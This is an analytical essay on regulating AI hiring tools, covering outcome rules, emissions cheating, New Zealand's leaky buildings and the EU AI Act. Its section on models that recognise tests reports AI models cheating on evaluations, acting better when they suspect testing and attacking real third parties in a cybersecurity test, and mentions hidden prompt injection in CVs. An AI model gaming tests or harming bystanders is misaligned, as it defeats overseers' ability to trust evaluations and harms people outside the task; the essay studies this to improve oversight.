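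Under the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark propose, the government sets the outcome and licenses private companies as regulators to achieve it. The target can be a number, such as the frequency of fraudulent transactions that banks approve, or a principle, such as no unjustifiable disparate impact in hiring. To get a licence, a company must show that its methods meet the target. Every employer that uses AI in hiring would then have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which could set requirements, monitor compliance and penalise violations. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better regulatory tools, such as software that continuously samples and audits a bank's transactions.

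The scheme could ease the problem of small samples. A private regulator with 50 employers as clients, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants, would have data on 5,000 people of each sex. If the employers all used the same tool, the regulator could detect a much smaller bias in it than any one employer could.

But the employers choose and pay the regulator that is supposed to discipline them, and many would prefer a lenient one. The government would have to revoke the licences of regulators that missed their targets, so it would need its own reliable measurements of what happened to applicants. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every circumstance. Such markets look most promising where outcomes are frequent and easy to verify, such as fraudulent payments, and least promising where a failure might go unnoticed for years.

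## When do outcome rules fail?

Other industries have used outcome rules for decades, with mixed results. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, calls the reasons for preferring them "largely theoretical and conjectural". His summary of the article, The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, lists four dangers of such rules:

- firms and campaigners still fight the rules in court
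- firms cheat
- firms satisfy the wording of a rule in ways that defeat its purpose
- regulators pursue one goal and damage another

Coglianese accepts that any kind of rule can fail in these ways. But he thinks outcome rules need closer monitoring than their supporters expect, because a firm free to choose its own method could choose a dishonest one.

### Clean in the laboratory

American officials used laboratory tests to check whether cars met legal emissions limits. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose onboard computers apparently detected the laboratory equipment, so the cars ran much more cleanly during the test than on the road. In The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese writes that the cars emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as people had assumed from the legal limits.

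The evasion lasted seven years, even though the law explicitly banned such "defeat devices". It ended because a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two Volkswagens on the road.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already faced a similar problem with truck engines. In the 1990s, manufacturers built engines that passed a laboratory test averaging results over more than a dozen combinations of speed and load. After some time on the road, the engines' computers allegedly changed the fuel mix, which made the engines more responsive but increased emissions. The manufacturers disputed the accusation but settled.

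The limit itself was sensible, and anyone with the right equipment could measure emissions. The rule failed because the test took place in a recognisable setting and the company controlled how its product behaved there. A vendor could cheat a bias audit the same way. If an auditor submits 500 pairs of CVs in one afternoon, with the CVs in each pair identical except for the names, the vendor's software could easily detect the pattern and give both CVs in each pair the same score.

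### Houses that nobody inspected

New Zealand's outcome-based building code failed without any such trick. The code, which took effect on 1 January 1993, replaced detailed building rules with broad goals, such as protecting people's health and safety, and let builders decide how to meet them. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the government wanted a more innovative and efficient building industry.

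May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, describes how New Zealand checked buildings for compliance. Local authorities approved buildings, but an owner could hire a private certifier instead, and the authorities had to accept the certifier's decision. The Building Act did not require inspections during construction and gave owners no specific legal protection against defects.

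Builders adopted cheaper methods, including new kinds of cladding, and many of the buildings leaked. The code contained no objective on providing shelter and little detail on keeping out moisture. Neither the local authorities nor the certifiers, who often lacked training, could judge whether an unfamiliar cladding system would work. Developers could choose a lenient district or certifier, and approval standards fell in what May calls a race to the bottom.

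Signs of damage appeared in the mid-1990s, but the leaks became a national scandal only in 2002. May's paper estimates that up to 18,000 homes were damaged, while The Regulatory Review later put the total at nearly 90,000 buildings. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, cite a liability of NZ$11.3 billion. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* treats that as the lowest of several estimates, which go as high as NZ$33 billion, or 18% of New Zealand's annual output.

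Volkswagen faced a clear limit and falsified the evidence. In New Zealand, the goal was vague and the people who signed the certificates did not know how to check whether a house met it, so honest builders could put up bad houses and believe they had complied. An employer who buys a CV tool labelled "bias-tested" may be in a similar position if neither the employer nor the tester knows what the test should have covered.

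### The conditions behind the failures

Some outcome rules fail because the measure is a poor substitute for the goal. US regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open. Manufacturers complied, but many adults could not open them either, and those who managed it often left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to require that adults be able to open the containers too. Similarly, a CV tool could meet a limit on the shortlisting gap by adding women whom the employer does not intend to interview.

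AI developers face the same difficulty when they measure what a model can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its score depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating, so a rule based on the raw score would have partly measured skill at exploiting the test.

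Other rules fail, even without fraud, because the test differs from real use. The first American standard for air bags used crash-test dummies the size of an average man. Air bags that passed protected many people but killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. Similarly, an auditor may test a CV tool on graduates' applications, but the tool may treat people returning to work after ten years away very differently.

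Outcome rules can also fail when harm is rare or delayed. If a harm is rare, a regulator may need an impractically large sample to detect it. If it is delayed, as with the leaking walls, thousands of people may have bought the product before the first complaint. May gives nuclear power as a case where safety outcomes are hard to measure. A badly managed plant can run for years without an accident through luck, and waiting for a meltdown to reveal the problem would be unacceptable.

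Even a common harm may go unnoticed if it is spread thinly. Someone who falls ill from breathing polluted air cannot tell which cars contributed. An applicant rejected by 20 employers cannot tell whether software was responsible, and each rejection looks ordinary on its own.

Regulators also need to trace a bad outcome to its cause. May found that linking standards to causes is hard in food safety. In hiring, women might be missing from a shortlist because the advertisement put them off, because the employer set a needless requirement or because the tool marked them down. The vendor and the employer can blame each other. Rerunning the tool on the same applications would settle part of the dispute, but only if someone had kept them.

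Outcome rules can also fail when the regulator lacks its own data. New Zealand had delegated enforcement of its building rules to local authorities, and *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* attributes part of the failure to weak feedback from them. Insurance and compensation law did not make up for this, because they failed to identify and price the main causes of the leaks. *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (May, 2007) finds accountability gaps in building, fire, food and nuclear safety, and warns that they can lead to subtle forms of "regulatory capture", in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. A regulator that relies on firms for all its measurements is particularly vulnerable to capture.

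### Does a good test result apply to untested cases?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test cases, cannot guarantee how an AI model will behave after release. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A test result supports a conclusion about untested cases only if testers know which factors cause the result.
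2. Engineers have that knowledge about car crashes. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand a slower one.
3. Nobody has it for deep-learning models, which rely on billions of learned correlations.
4. A model can therefore pass a benchmark and behave dangerously in use, and no one can put a reliable limit on the risk.

Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 dangerous requests, such as asking for help smuggling drugs, and wrote each in 20 ways. The variations differed only in details such as capital letters, punctuation and the wording of the instructions around the request. The researchers gave every variation to 11 language models and had another model judge the 35,200 answers. For most models, the safety score differed by at least 5% between the best and worst variations. For Mixtral 8x7B, the difference was as much as 20%.

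This is good evidence that one score on one set of wordings can mislead a regulator. It is weaker evidence of how common dangerous answers are, since the range compares the best of 20 variations with the worst. The models were also fairly small, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers found the weakness by testing behaviour, without a theory of why capital letters matter, so better tests can find some of what poor tests miss.

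The first step of the argument is too strong. If an auditor draws 2,000 applications at random from the past year and checks how the CV tool ranked them, she can estimate its error rate for the whole year. She doesn't need to know how the tool works, just as a pollster can predict an election without knowing why people vote as they do. But the estimate holds only for cases like those she sampled. It does not cover next year's version of the tool, a new type of job, or applicants who have learned which phrases raise their score. Stanovsky and colleagues are right about such cases, which matter a great deal for chatbots because users can type anything and sometimes try to provoke dangerous answers.

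Knowing the mechanism also protects people less than the crash example suggests. Engineers understood the physics of air bags, yet air bags that had passed a demanding test killed people in minor accidents. The test missed this danger because the testers had not varied the size of the passenger.

Regulators can manage with partial knowledge, as they do in medicine. Nobody is sure how lithium steadies a patient's mood, but doctors know that the kidneys remove it and that too much in the blood is poisonous. They therefore know that kidney disease makes a standard dose dangerous, and they test patients' blood regularly. Trials showed that the drug works, doctors use causal knowledge to predict who may react differently, and monitoring catches some of the patients for whom both the trial results and the predictions were wrong. Drug regulators also collect reports of side effects after approval,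 because trials are too small to reveal the rarest ones.

Aviation relies more on theory. Engineers can calculate the forces on a wing and then test it beyond anything they expect in flight. Regulators still require incident reports and can ground aircraft they have approved. They grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. Knowing how wings behave had not been enough to prevent the crashes, in which faulty readings from a single sensor led the aircraft's software to push the nose down.

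AI regulators are worse placed than drug regulators. Testers often don't know which features of an input matter, so they cannot be sure what to vary. A vendor can also change a model every few weeks, whereas a pill keeps the same formula. Tests are still worth running, but these differences support treating approval as provisional and collecting evidence for as long as a system is in use.

Stanovsky and colleagues reach a similar position. They propose compulsory human involvement and audits of real-world outputs for high-risk uses, and clear warnings for lower-risk ones. Auditing real-world outputs is a way to enforce an outcome rule, so their objection is to relying on tests before release rather than to outcome rules. Their reliance on human involvement is less convincing, because people who screen CVs often defer to biased recommendations, though they call for research on how to keep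 people from simply approving what the system recommends.

### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers had to build a device to detect the test, but advanced language models can often detect tests without being designed to, an ability known as evaluation awareness. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the same figure.

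A model that suspected a test in every conversation would score 100%, so the 96% does not measure how well the model tells tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured that ability by showing 12 models 746 records of tests and real conversations and asking which were which. Given one test and one real conversation, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Among the closed models, the newest from each company did best. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

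A model may also recognise a test without behaving differently because of it, and the evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured substantially improved the results if the description was correct and substantially worsened them if it was not.

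A small experiment fits that pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The figure fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The author calls the work very tentative, and the result comes from a single task. Still, it suggests that a newer model may respond to cues that had little effect on an older one.

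A simple calculation shows how this affects a regulator's confidence. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw, a test catches 80% of the flawed models that do not hide their flaw, and sound models always pass.

| Share of flawed models that behave well only in tests | Chance that a model which passes is flawed |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Half | 6% |
| All | 10% |

These invented figures show that a pass loses value gradually and becomes worthless only in the bottom row, where the regulator learns nothing from the test. A pass can still show that a model is *able* to behave well, which is useful when the worry is incompetence.

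A bad test result is still informative even if the model seemed to think that nothing was real. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task by tampering with software that others rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, regardless of whether the model reasoned that its targets were simulated. Hsu and Arnesen's findings suggest that some test failures will exaggerate the danger, but a regulator can check for this by comparing test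 results with real use.

This research might apply to a hiring tool built on a large language model. Hundreds of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name look like a bias test to a person, and could look like one to the model. The research doesn't apply to a scorecard or an ordinary neural network that ranks CVs by numerical score, because neither can reason about who is asking.

### Better measurements and larger penalties

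The most direct remedy is to measure how a system behaves in real use, as the researcher did with the two Volkswagens. OpenAI has begun to track how its models' behaviour differs between tests and real use, according to Hsu and Arnesen. For the CV tool, an auditor could place a few invented applicants in each of many real vacancies over several months, so that neither the vendor nor the model could pick them out. This would waste some recruiters' time, and the auditor would need legal permission to deceive them.

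Measuring a system in use also reveals problems that no short test could. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wider internal use, but saw the most concerning behaviour only later, while monitoring that use. However, the people affected bear the risk while the evidence is being gathered. Releasing a system in stages limits the number of people exposed, but it does not help with a harm that is catastrophic the first time it occurs.

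Larger penalties address deliberate evasion. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, advises agencies to consider them where fraud is likely or costly. For a firm that cares only about money, evasion pays if

gain from evasion > probability of being caught × penalty

If evasion is worth €10 million and the chance of being caught is 5%, the penalty must exceed €200 million to deter it. Doubling the chance of detection halves the penalty needed. Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the truck-engine manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million in 1998, then the EPA's largest enforcement settlement. Volkswagen later faced a $14.7 billion judgment. The earlier settlement evidently did not deter Volkswagen, as one would expect if the company thought nobody would test its cars on the road.

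Penalties are much less effective against mistakes than against deliberate wrongdoing. They could not deter New Zealand builders who believed the new cladding was sound, and several large firms went into receivership when the repair bills arrived. If a model behaves better in tests than in use without its vendor intending it, a heavy fine gives the vendor a reason to investigate but also a reason to avoid finding out. A regulator could reduce the second incentive by requiring vendors to compare behaviour in tests and in use, and by punishing failure to report a gap more severely than the gap itself.

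Examining a model's internal activity offers a second line of evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple probes could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts inside all six models it studied, though far from perfectly in some. Researchers can also alter this activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. An inspector who did this to a commercial model and saw its behaviour worsen would know that the ordinary test had overstated how well the model behaves.

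That experiment used a model with a planted habit, which is easier to expose than a habit that developed unnoticed. Anthropic has applied related methods to a commercial model, Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of its audit transcripts, the internal evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much, and a regulator would need to know both. Since interpretability methods cannot yet certify that a model is safe, such evidence is most useful for deciding which test results to doubt.

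### Where outcome rules work

An outcome rule works best when harm appears quickly and often, an independent party can measure it in real use and trace it to the system, and victims can recover or receive compensation. The same product can meet these conditions for one harm but not another.

| Harm | When it becomes visible | Traceable to the system? | Reversible? | Sensible role for an outcome rule |
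|---|---|---|---|---|
| The CV tool shortlists too few women | Within months, across many vacancies | Yes, by rerunning the tool on stored CVs | Partly | Main rule |
| The CV tool rejects people who would have done the job well | Usually never | Rarely | No | Minor, beside checks on data and design |
| A driverless taxi injures someone | At once | Usually, from the car's records | Often not | Main rule, with early action on dangerous conduct |
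| An AI agent helps to disable a power grid | Perhaps only when it happens | Uncertain | No | Last resort, after compulsory precautions |

Where an outcome rule can play only a minor part, regulators have to rely more on design rules and management duties, which have weaknesses of their own. New Zealand's response to its leaking buildings is a useful precedent. Both official inquiries still supported setting goals for builders rather than returning to the old prescriptive rules. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes the regime that replaced the failed one in 2004 as still based on performance but more conservative.

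## What must be documented before a high-risk system is sold in the EU, and does it make systems safer?

Few real outcomes can be measured before a product goes on sale, so at this stage the AI Act relies mainly on management-based rules, which require a firm to study its own risks, act on them and keep records. These duties are in Chapter III of the Act. From 2 December 2027, a vendor must meet them before it puts a new CV tool on the market.

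A system with one of the listed uses is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*). A program that converts CVs into a standard layout might qualify. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing their personal data to evaluate them. A tool that ranks applicants does this, so its vendor has to comply.

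### Risks, data and accuracy

Article 9 requires the vendor to run a risk management system for as long as the tool exists. The vendor must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, and take measures against them. It must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as an employer choosing nurses with a tool trained on applications for office jobs.

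The vendor must remove risks through design as far as technically feasible. It must control those it cannot remove, and give employers the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who decides this or by what standard, so the vendor makes the first judgment.

The vendor must also test the tool before selling it, against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance. This is useful because a vendor that has written down a maximum gap between men and women can't quietly raise it after seeing the results. But the vendor chooses the threshold and could choose a lenient one.

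Article 10 requires the vendor to record where its data came from and what it assumes the data measure, look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. These requirements are quite flexible because the vendor has to decide what "sufficiently" means, although Coglianese and Crum treat them as a fixed "guardrail" and call Article 9 a flexible "leash".

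Representative data would not have fixed Amazon's tool. A model can learn to prefer men from data that represent past applicants perfectly, if most of those applicants were men. The duty to look for bias is more useful here, because it applies even when the data accurately record an unfair past.

Article 15 comes closest to an outcome rule. It requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the tool's life, and the vendor must state the tool's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for employers. The article sets no minimum. The Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 74*) ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, but the vendor still has to propose a figure.

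The vendor's choice of measure can matter as much as the figure. Suppose 400 people apply for a group of similar posts and 40 of them are suitable. Accuracy here is the share of the 400 whom the tool classifies correctly.

| Tool | Applicants shortlisted | Suitable applicants shortlisted | Mistakes | Accuracy | Share of suitable applicants found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone | 0 | 0 | 40 | 90% | 0% |
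| Cautious | 18 | 16 | 26 | 93.5% | 40% |
| Generous | 50 | 30 | 30 | 92.5% | 75% |

The cautious tool has the highest accuracy but misses 24 of the 40 suitable applicants. Its vendor could truthfully declare 93.5% accuracy, and an employer who compared tools on accuracy alone would buy it over a rival that misses fewer suitable applicants. The same figure could also hide a large difference in the tool's results for men and women.

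A declared accuracy level still constrains the vendor to some extent, because the tool must perform consistently. If a vendor declares 93.5% and the tool delivers 80%, an authority can prove the shortfall. An authority could also argue that the declared level was never appropriate, but it would have little to compare it with until common tests exist. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but not to use them to set a minimum level.

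The robustness duties are more specific. The vendor must eliminate or reduce feedback loops as far as possible. If the tool keeps learning from the people employers hire, its own past recommendations become its training data, and a small initial preference can grow. The vendor must also protect the tool against manipulation, such as an applicant hiding instructions to a language model in white text on a white page.

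### What goes in the file

Article 11 requires the vendor to write technical documentation before the sale and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents. For the CV tool, they include:

- the tool's intended purpose, and how it works with other software
- the general logic of the system and its algorithms
- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- what the tool optimises for, and any trade-offs the vendor made to comply with the Act
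- the origin of the training data, and how the vendor selected, labelled and cleaned them
- dated and signed test reports, including tests for discriminatory effects
- expected accuracy, overall and for the specific groups on which employers will use the tool
- an account of why the chosen performance measures suit this tool

A competent inspector could learn a lot from this file. If the vendor trained the tool to imitate past hiring decisions, the inspector should be able to find that in the file, and the vendor must give a reason for it. Pamuk wants institutions to give a similar justification for what their systems optimise, but wants citizens to judge it. The vendor keeps the file for the authorities and does not have to publish it.

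The file would not explain why the applicant ranked 212th got that rank. Annex IV requires a description of the system's general logic, which a vendor can provide even for an opaque network by describing the type of model, the goal of training and the inputs. The vendor must also describe the technical measures that help employers interpret the tool's outputs, but it does not have to explain each output. An applicant's right to an explanation comes from a separate provision, Article 86.

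The logs may preserve some of the evidence about her case. Article 12 requires the tool to be able to record events automatically, so that people can later identify risks and monitor its operation. This is a design rule because it prescribes a feature of the product. For remote biometric identification, the article lists what the logs must contain, including the input data that led to a match. It has no such list for hiring tools, so the vendor must decide whether the log links each score to the CV and the version of the model used to produce it.

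Vendors and employers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. If an applicant complains after eight months, the logs may be gone, and nobody could then rerun the tool on the old applications to trace the cause of a gap. Keeping every CV for years would create a privacy risk, but the vendor could store a coded version of the inputs with the score.

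Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for the whole process. It lists 13 elements, including design control, testing, data management, incident reporting and a statement of which managers and staff are responsible for what. That statement is the most valuable element for accountability, because an investigator can ask a named person why nobody acted on a bad test result. The vendor must keep its documentation on the tool and the quality management system for ten years after the tool goes on the market.

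A vendor that builds its tool on another company's language model may know little about the model's training data. Article 25 therefore requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the vendor needs to comply. The Digital Omnibus made breaches of this duty subject to fines. The duty doesn't apply to suppliers of free and open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

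### The vendor checks itself

Before selling the tool, the vendor needs a conformity assessment, which checks that the tool meets the Act's requirements. For some high-risk systems, a "notified body" carries out the assessment. A notified body is an independent organisation, usually a private company, that a member state has approved for the task. Jacobs and colleagues explain that Article 43 does not involve a notified body for most of the uses listed in Annex III, including employment, education and law enforcement. Providers of these systems follow a procedure called internal control instead.

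The procedure in Annex VI has three steps. The vendor verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements. It then verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool match that documentation. If it is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, the sign of compliance also found on toys and electrical goods in the EU.

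The Act doesn't require an outsider to test a CV tool before it carries the CE mark, though an employer who sees the mark may reasonably assume that one has. New Zealand's leaking houses at least had a certifier who was not the builder, though the certifier often lacked the knowledge to judge them. A CV tool's vendor knows its product well but has a direct interest in passing it, and under the Act only the risk of a later inspection discourages it from passing a tool that should fail.

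The vendor must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the tool, unless it planned the changes and described them in the original assessment. A vendor that retrains its model every month can therefore describe the retraining in advance and assess the tool once, provided that later versions stay within the limits it described. This exception makes frequent updates workable, but the wider the vendor sets the limits, the more the tool can change without a new assessment.

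After the assessment, Article 49 requires the vendor to register the tool in an EU database, which the public can search for most uses. The entry includes the tool's purpose, a short description of its inputs and operating logic, and the instructions for use, which contain the declared accuracy. A journalist or a rival could compare vendors' declared accuracy, although the comparison will mean little if each vendor uses a different measure.

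Public authorities must also register their use of high-risk systems, and may not use one that is missing from the database. Private employers have no such duty. An applicant can therefore use the database to find out that a CV tool exists, but not whether the company that rejected her uses it. Unless a separate duty to inform applicants fills this gap, complaints may be as rare as they were in New York.

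| Provision | Duty | Type of rule | Who checks before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Find, reduce and keep reviewing risks | Management | Vendor |
| Article 10 | Use suitable data and look for bias | Management, with some design requirements | Vendor |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Write the technical documentation | Management | Vendor |
| Article 12 | Build in automatic logs | Design | Vendor |
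| Article 15 | Reach and declare an appropriate level of accuracy | Outcome, at a level the vendor proposes | Vendor |
| Article 17 | Run a quality management system | Management | Vendor |
| Article 43 | Assess conformity | Management | Vendor |
| Article 49 | Register the tool | Management, through disclosure | Vendor makes the entry; no approval needed |
| Article 27 | Assess effects on fundamental rights | Management | Public deployer, which notifies the authority |

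Authorities can demand the file and the logs at any time, which gives vendors a reason to do the work properly. But the Act doesn't require anyone outside the vendor to open a CV tool's file before the tool starts ranking applicants.

### The missing standards

A harmonised standard would make words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently" easier to apply. This is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. Following it is voluntary, but a vendor that does so is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without a standard, a vendor must work out its own method and document why that method is good enough.

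The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed it, which was one reason the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The standards bodies now have 16 more months to finish before the duties begin for hiring tools. The Commission must also request standards that would let manufacturers comply with both the AI Act and product safety laws at once.

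The lack of standards affects vendors unequally. A company selling a biometric system, such as facial recognition, can assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or "common specifications", which the Commission can adopt in their place. Otherwise it needs a notified body to do the assessment. The CV tool's vendor assesses itself whether or not it has applied standards. If standards are late again, the Act will require more outside scrutiny of facial recognition but not of hiring tools, even though self-assessment is less reliable without standards in both cases.

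Standards also may not fill the gap in Article 15. A standard that covers every kind of high-risk system can hardly specify how accurate a CV tool should be. It is more likely to prescribe how vendors should choose a measure, collect test data and report uncertainty. That would still be useful, because vendors that measured accuracy in the same way would produce comparable figures. But it would not address Hadfield and Clark's objection to leaving questions of fairness to industry committees.

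### What the Digital Omnibus simplified

The July 2026 amendments left Articles 9, 12 and 15 unchanged, and most of their savings came from reducing paperwork. Small and medium-sized companies could already document a system in a simplified way. The amendments extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies that are too large to count as small or medium-sized but have fewer than 750 employees. The Commission must produce a simplified form, and notified bodies must accept it.

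Small and medium-sized companies may also simplify parts of their quality management system, an option that the original Act gave only to firms with fewer than ten employees. A company does not qualify if it has partner or linked enterprises, so a large group cannot use this option by selling its tool through a small subsidiary. The Commission must write guidelines on which parts companies may simplify, and the amended Act still requires the same level of protection.

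The most questionable saving concerns systems exempted from the high-risk category. A provider that relies on the exemption must still register its system, although the Commission originally proposed dropping this duty. The provider must name the condition it relies on, but no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. It must also keep a written assessment that the authorities can ask to see.

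Leaving out the published summary saves the provider very little work, since it has to write down its reasons anyway, and makes abuse harder to spot. Suppose a vendor describes its CV tool as "preparatory" because a recruiter makes the final decision. A trade union could read that argument in a published summary and point out that the tool ranks people. If no summary is published, the union sees only the name of the condition the vendor relies on, and an authority must decide whether to request the rest.

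### When the employer is a public body

A city council that buys the CV tool must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Article 27 requires this assessment from public bodies, and from private companies that provide public services, for most kinds of high-risk system. It also requires one from deployers of systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer using the same CV tool does not have to do the assessment, however many applicants it screens.

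The council must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the tool, who is likely to be affected, and which specific harms they could face. It must also explain how people will oversee the tool and what it will do if those harms occur, including how applicants can complain. The council can answer these questions better than the vendor because it knows more about its applicants. For example, the vendor may know that its tool does worse on foreign qualifications, but not that a third of the council's applicants trained abroad.

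The council then sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a template that the AI Office must provide, but it does not have to wait for approval. It may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or on one by the vendor. Since the Digital Omnibus, it can also copy relevant parts of the impact assessment that data protection law requires. Reuse is sensible where the questions overlap, but it becomes a problem if many councils submit the vendor's text with only the name changed, because the main reason for asking each council is to learn the local facts.

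### Does compulsory planning reduce harm?

No one can yet measure how these duties affect AI systems, because the duties have not started to apply. The best available evidence comes from industries that have had similar rules for decades.

In 2003, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer studied management-based rules in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and set out when a regulator should use them. A regulator can prescribe one method if firms are much alike, or set a target if it can measure the result. Management-based rules make most sense when both firms differ widely and their results are hard to measure. Coglianese and Lazer also warned that these rules involve the regulator deeply in a firm's operations, and that people may disagree about what good management is.

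High-risk AI as a whole fits these conditions quite well, because the same articles cover systems as different as CV tools, exam marking and power grid controls. The CV tool fits them only in part. It may reject good candidates, which is hard to measure, so a duty to investigate suits that risk. But a gap in shortlisting rates can be measured, so by Coglianese and Lazer's test it calls for an outcome rule, and the Act imposes only a duty to look for bias.

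The strongest evidence that planning works is a 2007 study by Lori Bennear. Fourteen US states had passed laws requiring factories to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution. Massachusetts, for example, required a new plan every two years and had a certified planner review it, but did not require the factory to carry out the plan. Bennear compared how toxic releases changed at just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without such laws. This removes the effect of nationwide changes, such as cleaner technology.

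She estimated that the laws reduced releases by roughly 30%, although the effect faded after about six years. Plants with a planning duty were also more likely to change their processes to create less waste. The reduction is impressive for rules that mostly required thinking and writing, and it suggests that many managers had never looked for easy savings. The fading suggests that those savings ran out or that the plans became routine.

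The study relied on the plants' own reports of their releases, and states that chose to pass these laws may have differed from the others in ways that also reduced pollution. Total weight is also a crude measure of harm, since a kilogram of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a kilogram of another.

Food safety gives a second example. Under a system called HACCP, a food company identifies each point where contamination could occur, sets limits there (such as a minimum temperature), monitors them and records what it does when something goes wrong. Coglianese and Crum cite Minor and Parrett's 2017 study of the US Food and Drug Administration's rule for fruit and vegetable juice as evidence that foodborne illness fell after such rules took effect.

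However, the juice rule required producers not only to have a plan but also to treat juice to reduce the most relevant germ 100,000-fold. A producer with a good plan but a weak treatment broke the law. Any fall in illness could therefore be due to the planning, the target or both.

American factories faced no such target under the planning laws, but they had to report their releases to a public register every year, so neighbours and journalists could see whether a plan had worked. In both cases, somebody could compare the plan with a number that meant the same thing at every firm. The AI Act requires a plan from the vendor but no such number, which is the main reason for caution about applying the results to it. Requiring vendors to report shortlisting rates in a standard form would make hiring tools much more like the cases where planning seems to have worked.

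### The dispute over using this approach for AI

Coglianese and Crum favour this approach because AI is varied and changes quickly, and because developers can know more about it than any agency. Unlike a fixed rule, a duty to keep searching for risks can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when the law was written.

Coglianese and Crum give the example of a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona one night in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but could not determine what she was. No regulator could have written a rule for every such situation, but they suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have called for more testing at night.

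The example supports planning, but it depends on an outside reviewer, which the vendor of a CV tool does not need. Coglianese and Crum accept that firms may "go through the motions", and conclude that regulators or other outsiders must audit the plans. By that standard, the Act's rules for hiring tools are incomplete. They require a plan but leave the audit to authorities, who may not ask for the file.

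Vendors could realistically treat the documentation as box-ticking. A vendor could list "gender bias" as a medium risk, name "regular testing" as the remedy and sign the form without changing the tool. Language models can now draft such a document in minutes, so a long, polished one is little evidence that the vendor did the work. An inspector would learn more by picking one test report from the file and asking the vendor to repeat the test in front of her. She could do this with a small sample of vendors, and the others would know they could be checked too.

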